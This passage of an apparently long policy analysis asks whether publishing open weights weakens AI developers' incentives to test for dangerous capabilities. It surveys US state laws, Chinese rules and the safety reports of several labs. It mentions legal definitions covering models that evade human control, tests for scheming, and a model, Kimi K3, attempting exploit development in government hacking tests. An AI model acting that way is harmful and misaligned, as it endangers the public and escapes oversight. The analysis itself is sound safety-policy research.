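Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba have revenue far above the limit, so only the training threshold could exempt their models from the rules. A young company that publishes weights and earns little could release a model of the same size with almost no safety information. California's legislature recognised this gap and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

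Neither law specifies a test. The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 said that it only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The final law is a little stricter, since a large developer must describe its thresholds and can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the developer writes that framework. It has to run a worst-case fine-tuning test before every open-weight release if it promises to, but it can choose to promise only a standard set of benchmark questions. Because it can be fined for breaking its promises, a cautious developer has a reason to make fewer of them.

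The laws do limit some ways of avoiding bad news. A large developer cannot skip its assessments unnoticed, because it must publish a summary of them, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest report of a weak test is probably legal. California also forbids developers to retaliate against risk-assessment staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. That protection, like the EU's whistleblower channel, could do more for testing than the published summary.

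The definition of catastrophic risk affects what developers will look for. It covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The definition might not cover a criminal who directs an open-weight model through each step of a hack, though this kind of misuse was a large part of what worried people about GLM-5.3.

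The definition is stricter in one respect than many open-weight developers' reasoning. It lets a developer disregard information that is already public in a similar form only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A rival's open-weight model does not qualify, so the laws partly block the marginal-risk argument, which lets each developer justify its release by pointing to the previous one.

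State fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, while the EU could fine it 3%. Neither state law provides for withdrawing a dangerous model. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a developer that stands to gain tens of millions of dollars from a release, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

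New York requires more than California in some ways. Large developers have to register with the state and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. As in the EU, the incident deadlines matter less for open-weight models.

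Independent audits would make it harder for developers to rely on weak tests. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed, according to a later California Assembly analysis. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms, as StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports.

### Whether Washington has displaced the states

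As of early December 2026, federal action had not overridden either law. The review framework is voluntary and sets no rules that conflict with them. Congress could override them, and SB 53 explicitly states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

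*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the blocking power covered open weights and officials could use it before release, it would do much more to encourage testing than the state laws it replaced. If Congress instead copied the exclusion in the White House framework, open-weight developers would lose their state duties and gain no federal ones.

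### China

China's government supports open models, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. A State Council plan of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. The country's binding rules mainly cover services. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

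The measures have no exemption for open-weight models, but they exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that only uploads weights therefore seems to fall outside them, while one that opens a chatbot does not. This resembles the American arrangement, which has a check on hosting but not on publishing. The effect on Chinese developers is probably smaller, because the best-known ones already run public services and must register anyway.

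Registration also affects open-weight models indirectly. In 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued requirements that companies use a registered model if they build a public service on someone else's. An open-weight developer that wanted Chinese businesses to adopt its model therefore had a commercial reason to register it.

The tests mostly cover unlawful or harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. TC260's requirements list 31 risks, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check a sample of the model's answers. A model could pass by refusing to answer, so the developer learns little about whether a retrained version could help someone make a pathogen.

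TC260's separate AI safety governance framework, from 2025, discusses weapons misuse and loss of control, and warns that flaws in open models can spread to everything built on them. The framework is voluntary, though companies that depend on official goodwill may hesitate to ignore it.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards could create a stronger duty by applying to the decision to publish weights, which the service rules don't cover. DeepSeek published its release policy on 3 December. The timing is consistent with preparing for regulation, though DeepSeek may have been working on the policy well before the announcement. A developer that expects the law to require tests has a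 reason to hire testers now, but if it expects the law to keep some weights private, it also has a reason to publish those weights before the law takes effect.

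## What open-weight developers have tested and published

If openness weakens the incentive to test, open-weight developers should test less than comparable closed-weight developers. Outsiders mostly see only what developers publish, and open-weight developers as a group publish much less. But a few of them have published more than some closed-weight developers, and how much a developer publishes correlates with its country at least as closely as with whether it releases its weights.

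### Reviews of open-weight models

The broadest count comes from a review by Paskov and colleagues, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in May 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights, so they propose four approaches of their own and check open-weight models against them. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, one met all four and most met none, which leaves at most 17 that met some but not all.

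This record is poor, but the review can't show that openness is the cause, because it covers only open-weight models and gives no figure for hosts. Its standard is also stricter than ordinary practice, so a developer could run the usual biology and hacking tests and still not meet it. The review ends before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.AI released GLM-5.3.

Casper and colleagues, whose review shares an author with RAND's, looked at the documents for ten popular open-weight models from 2025. All five American developers (Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft) at least mentioned choosing training data for safety. Of the other five, Alibaba mentioned it in one to three sentences, while DeepSeek, Z.AI, South Korea's LG and a university group did not mention it. Openness cannot explain this difference, since every model was open.

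Casper and colleagues warn that a developer marked "no mention" may still have chosen its training data with safety in mind.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety-related words. The number of such words depended mostly on which company had made the model. Meta and Google used many, while the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, mostly contained few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation.

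That last result suggests that public attention does not make developers careful. If it did, the most popular models should have the fullest safety documentation. The evidence is limited, though, because even the least popular of these models has many users, and because the measure counts mentions of a danger rather than tests for it. A model card that warns vaguely about chemical weapons counts the same as one that reports a measured result. At least one word about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared for 256 of the models, far more than can have had a serious test.

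### Open-weight developers and hosts compared

The best comparison between open-weight developers and hosts is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded that evidence.

The index records tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and other misalignment, and manipulation. It doesn't label models as open or hosted, so the table adds those labels. Alibaba has traditionally kept its "Max" models on its own servers, so the table treats Qwen 3.5 Max as hosted.

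| Developer and model | Form of release | Areas with reported tests | Outside testing before release | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 5 | Yes | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 5 | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 4 | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Hosted | 4 | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Hosted | 4 | None specified | D− |
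| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Hosted | 0 | None mentioned | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Open | 0 | None mentioned | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0 | None mentioned | F |
| Z.AI, GLM-5 | Open | 0 | None commissioned | F |

The number of areas a developer tests is a weak indicator of the quality of its testing. xAI covered as many areas as OpenAI, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment. For biology, xAI mostly reported scores on question sets, while OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 could design DNA sequences and pick out proteins that bind to a target.

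A developer with a zero may still have run tests. According to the index, Z.AI released the same version of GLM-5 that had been through its final safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of those evaluations. Z.AI also reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, the hacking benchmark. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment because Z.AI presented it as a measure of performance.

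In the table, country fits the pattern of reported tests even better than openness does. All five American companies reported tests, and none of the four companies from China and France did. The view that openness discourages testing also has strong support, since five of the six hosts reported tests and none of the three open-weight developers did.

If neither factor mattered and the four companies with no reported tests were a random draw from the nine, all three open-weight developers would be among those four about once in 21 draws. The four would be exactly the non-American companies once in 126. These odds are only a rough guide, because the institute did not choose its companies at random. They differ only because of Alibaba, the one company in the table that is a host but not American.

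Hosting has not always led to testing either. In the institute's tables from July 2025, Future of Life Institute staff wrote "No tests reported" for xAI, a host, and for DeepSeek and Zhipu (since renamed Z.AI). That November, xAI published tests of Grok 4.1 in several areas, including some on a version without its safeguards. xAI hosted its flagship throughout, so something else must have changed, perhaps the criticism it was receiving or the rules it expected.

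None of the nine companies reported running a trial to measure how much its model in the table helped people do something dangerous, or paying independent experts to check the company's own evaluations. These are the two most demanding kinds of scrutiny. Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a laboratory study of novices included an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. So hosts, too, leave out expensive tests when nobody requires them.

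The index also leaves out Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight models. The experts who graded the companies knew which one they were grading and could decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so the counts of reported tests are more useful here than the grades.

### Companies that have done both

Among companies that have released both open-weight and closed models, Meta provides the best evidence that openness reduces testing, or at least the publication of results. Meta released Llama 4's weights in April 2025 without publishing an assessment of the model against the company's own safety framework. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, lists no Meta tests of whether its models can automate AI research.

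A year later Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private and published a long safety report. Meta had tested a version trained to help without refusing, given it tools for hacking and biology, and brought in eight outside organisations. Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", which allowed a release.

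That result was useful to Meta because it was hosting the model. If it had published the weights, users could have removed the safeguards that made the release acceptable, and Meta would have had to withhold the weights or break its own rule. This matches how a host would be expected to use a test under the decision model.

But the model and the law had changed along with the form of release. Muse Spark was stronger, so there was more for tests to find, and California's SB 53 had come into force. Meta's plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 offers a better comparison, because the company, the law and much of the model would stay the same. If the report on the open version contained much less, openness would be the most likely reason.

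OpenAI, by contrast, tried harder to draw out dangerous abilities in its open model, gpt-oss, than in its best hosted models of the time, even though gpt-oss was weaker overall. According to the Future of Life Institute, in July 2025 OpenAI tested versions of its hosted models without safety training but reported no fine-tuning for particular dangerous tasks. A month later, it published the results of fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology and hacking.

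OpenAI concentrated its extra work on the areas where retraining by an attacker seemed most likely to matter, rather than doing more in every area. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists three tests: fixing faults in real software, reproducing changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made to its code, and replicating published AI research. The July table shows that OpenAI had run those three tests and two others on its hosted flagship, and that METR had also evaluated that model.

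This is good evidence that a company can respond to openness by testing more. It is less clear how far this applies to other developers, because gpt-oss was an unusual release for OpenAI and the company had a large safety team.

Even a comparison within one company can mislead. Google reported tests in all five areas for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including an experiment on whether conversations with the model changed people's beliefs. For the open model Gemma 3, it reported a "low risk level" for misuse, as quoted in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), and Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is about a year newer, and Google doesn't publish the weights of its best models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) classes Gemma as "non-frontier" and Llama 4 Maverick as frontier. Google may well have tested Gemma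 less because Gemma could do less harm, which would be sensible whether or not it published the weights.

Alibaba also releases both open-weight and hosted models, and it has published little about the safety of either. The index lists no dangerous-capability tests for Qwen 3.5 Max, which is hosted, and the open Qwen models come with sparse safety documentation. If openness were the main reason Alibaba publishes so little, we would expect it to have published more about its hosted model.

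### The leading Chinese releases

**DeepSeek** published R1 on 20 January 2025 and reported no dangerous-capability tests. *Nature* published the R1 paper that September with a safety evaluation, which compared R1 with other models on benchmarks of harmful answers, in several languages and under jailbreaking attempts. DeepSeek judged the model's safety to be moderate on its own and higher with DeepSeek's filters running. It also acknowledged that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections.

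The published evaluation of R1 was a real improvement in openness about safety, but it mostly tested safeguards. It measured how often R1 answered harmful requests, but not how much the answers would help someone build a weapon. It also appeared about eight months after the weights, so it could not have affected their release.

The improvement did not last. When DeepSeek released V4, its next major release, in April 2026, it again published nothing that the institute could count as a dangerous-capability test. In late November, Concordia AI published the fullest assessment of a V4 model, which DeepSeek had commissioned on the August version. In its December policy, DeepSeek promises to test before each open release, which would change its pattern of publishing safety results months after release.

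Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking abilities of **Moonshot**'s Kimi K3 in the days between its hosted launch and the release of its weights. They describe the tests in a joint preliminary assessment (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests.

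Moonshot released the weights with a technical report and its own licence. The licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and products above a certain size to carry Moonshot's branding. These conditions protect Moonshot's business but don't stop someone from using a private copy for an attack.

K3 got outside testing before its weights were released, which is rare for open-weight models. But the government testers had only days, and Moonshot did not publicly change its plans in response. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute would run its usual set of hacking tests on K3 once the weights were public, which was too late to inform the release.

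**Alibaba** did better on other kinds of safety evidence than on dangerous capabilities. The institute's reviewers said that it disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. Alibaba evidently has staff who can run and write up safety tests, so its silence on weapons and hacking is harder to attribute to a lack of ability, although biological tests need different specialists.

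**Z.AI** changed the most within a few months. It told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5 in February 2026. By August it was working with outside security teams and publishing several hacking scores, and it delayed GLM-5.3's weights for further tests. Z.AI was a Chinese company that published its models' weights throughout, so neither fact can explain the change. Its models had become better at hacking, which gave the company more cause for concern and also a more capable product to sell.

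### Which explanation fits best

Five explanations could account for much of the difference between developers. The table gives one comparison for and one against each.

| Explanation | Comparison in its favour | Comparison against it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Meta published far more about Muse Spark than about Llama 4 | OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks but reported no such tests of its hosted models at the time |
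| Country | In the index, every American company reported tests and no other company did | Meta, an American company, published no assessment of Llama 4 |
| Size and budget | Google and OpenAI reported many costly tests | Alibaba is very large and reported none |
| Distance from the frontier | Google reported more tests for Gemini than for the weaker Gemma | Thinking Machines tested Inkling more than DeepSeek reported testing the similar V4 |
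| Legal exposure | Meta's fuller report came after California's law took effect | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported tests before it did |

Inkling and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are both open-weight models and are about equally capable. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index of 148.5 for Inkling and 149.1 for the April version of V4-Pro. Thinking Machines retrained Inkling to remove its refusals and had four outside organisations test it, while DeepSeek reported no dangerous-capability tests of V4. Openness and capability can't explain that difference, since the models are similar in both.

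A lack of money probably can't explain the missing test reports either. Alibaba reported no such tests, though it has far more revenue than Thinking Machines, a young company that did. A small budget may still matter for a university group or a start-up that trains one modest model, and such developers probably account for some of the model families that failed RAND's standard.

Being far from the frontier is a good reason not to run expensive biology tests on a small model that knows little biology. That argument hardly applies to Kimi K3, because *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes it as very near the frontier at release. On one test of office work, K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

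A developer's country fits the most comparisons, but it doesn't explain them without a reason why country matters. One possible reason is the law. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address frontier AI risks. Shenzhen requires an assessment before some high-risk uses of AI, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are all based elsewhere. A lack of binding rules can't explain Mistral's record, since Mistral is subject to the EU's AI Act and has signed its Code of Practice. However, the Code lets a company report to the AI Office and publish very little, so Mistral may have run tests that it hasn't made public.

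The difference between countries may also reflect different audiences. American developers publish safety reports partly because researchers, journalists and customers there expect them. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. If so, American and Chinese companies differ more in what they publish than in what they test.

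The comparison between Llama 4 and Muse Spark is still the best reason to think that openness also matters. Meta is rich and American and already had a safety framework when it released Llama 4, so most other explanations don't apply. But this is only one company, and it changed its approach only once. OpenAI, the other American company with a clear before and after, moved in the opposite direction.

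### Tests that nobody published

All of these comparisons measure what developers publish better than what they test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends reporting a model's form of access separately from its behaviour and documentation. It also cautions against concluding from open weights alone that a developer invests less in safety.

Published reports could understate or overstate how well a developer tests its models. An open-weight developer may see no point in writing a long report when anyone can test the model themselves. A developer that hosts its model has more reason to publish, because customers and governments can't inspect the weights. Openness could then reduce published evidence without reducing testing. But a host can more easily hide a weak test, since outsiders will have trouble repeating it.

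The institute sent all nine companies a survey that included questions about outside testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Z.AI replied, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Of the three companies with open-weight flagships in the index, only one has said whether it commissioned outside tests, and it said it had not. The institute notes that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

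Developers rarely report how much effort they put into testing, either. Two developers could each write that they tested a model's hacking ability, even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent three months.

### How to find out

The ideal experiment would randomly assign developers either to publish a finished model's weights or to host the model, then record how much each spent on testing. No company would agree to that, so a realistic study would follow companies that release both open-weight and hosted models, such as OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Alibaba, and collect their internal records.

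For each model, researchers would need to know when the company decided how to release it, how many staff-days and how much computing the company used to test for dangerous capabilities, what it found, and what it did next. They would compare models of similar capability, and would use companies that always host their models, rather than releasing the weights, to account for changes affecting all developers.

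Suppose one company spends 200 staff-days testing a hosted model and 150 testing its next model, whose weights it plans to publish. Over the same period, a company that hosts both its models goes from 200 staff-days to 180. If the first company would otherwise have followed the same trend, its plan to publish the weights accounts for 30 of the 50 staff-days it cut. With only a handful of companies, one unusual model could change the result, so a study making this comparison would need many releases over several years.

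Researchers need to know when a developer decided how to release a model, because test results can determine that decision. A company might test ten models equally hard and find three of them dangerous. It hosts those three and writes long reports about their safeguards, then publishes the weights of the other seven with a short note that they passed. To an outsider, the company would seem to test its hosted models more thoroughly. To avoid this error, researchers would have to group models by the form of release the company planned before testing them.

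Only a regulator or an evaluator working inside the companies could get such records. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from any developer of general-purpose models. But developers of models below the systemic-risk level do not have to run dangerous-capability tests, and those that qualify for the open-source exemption do not have to keep records of any they do run. Illinois has also passed SB 315, which will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028 and to publish redacted audit reports. The auditors will check whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, so their reports may show which promised tests a company skipped.

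Researchers could run a cheaper experiment now. They could describe an imaginary model to safety staff and managers at AI companies, tell a random half of them that the company will host it and the other half that it will publish the weights, and ask each person to set a testing budget and a release date. Random assignment would remove the differences in country, money and capability that make the public record hard to interpret. People may be more generous with an imaginary budget than a real one, but this would apply to both groups, so a large difference between them would still be informative. The researchers could then repeat the exercise with a bad test result and ask who would still release the model.
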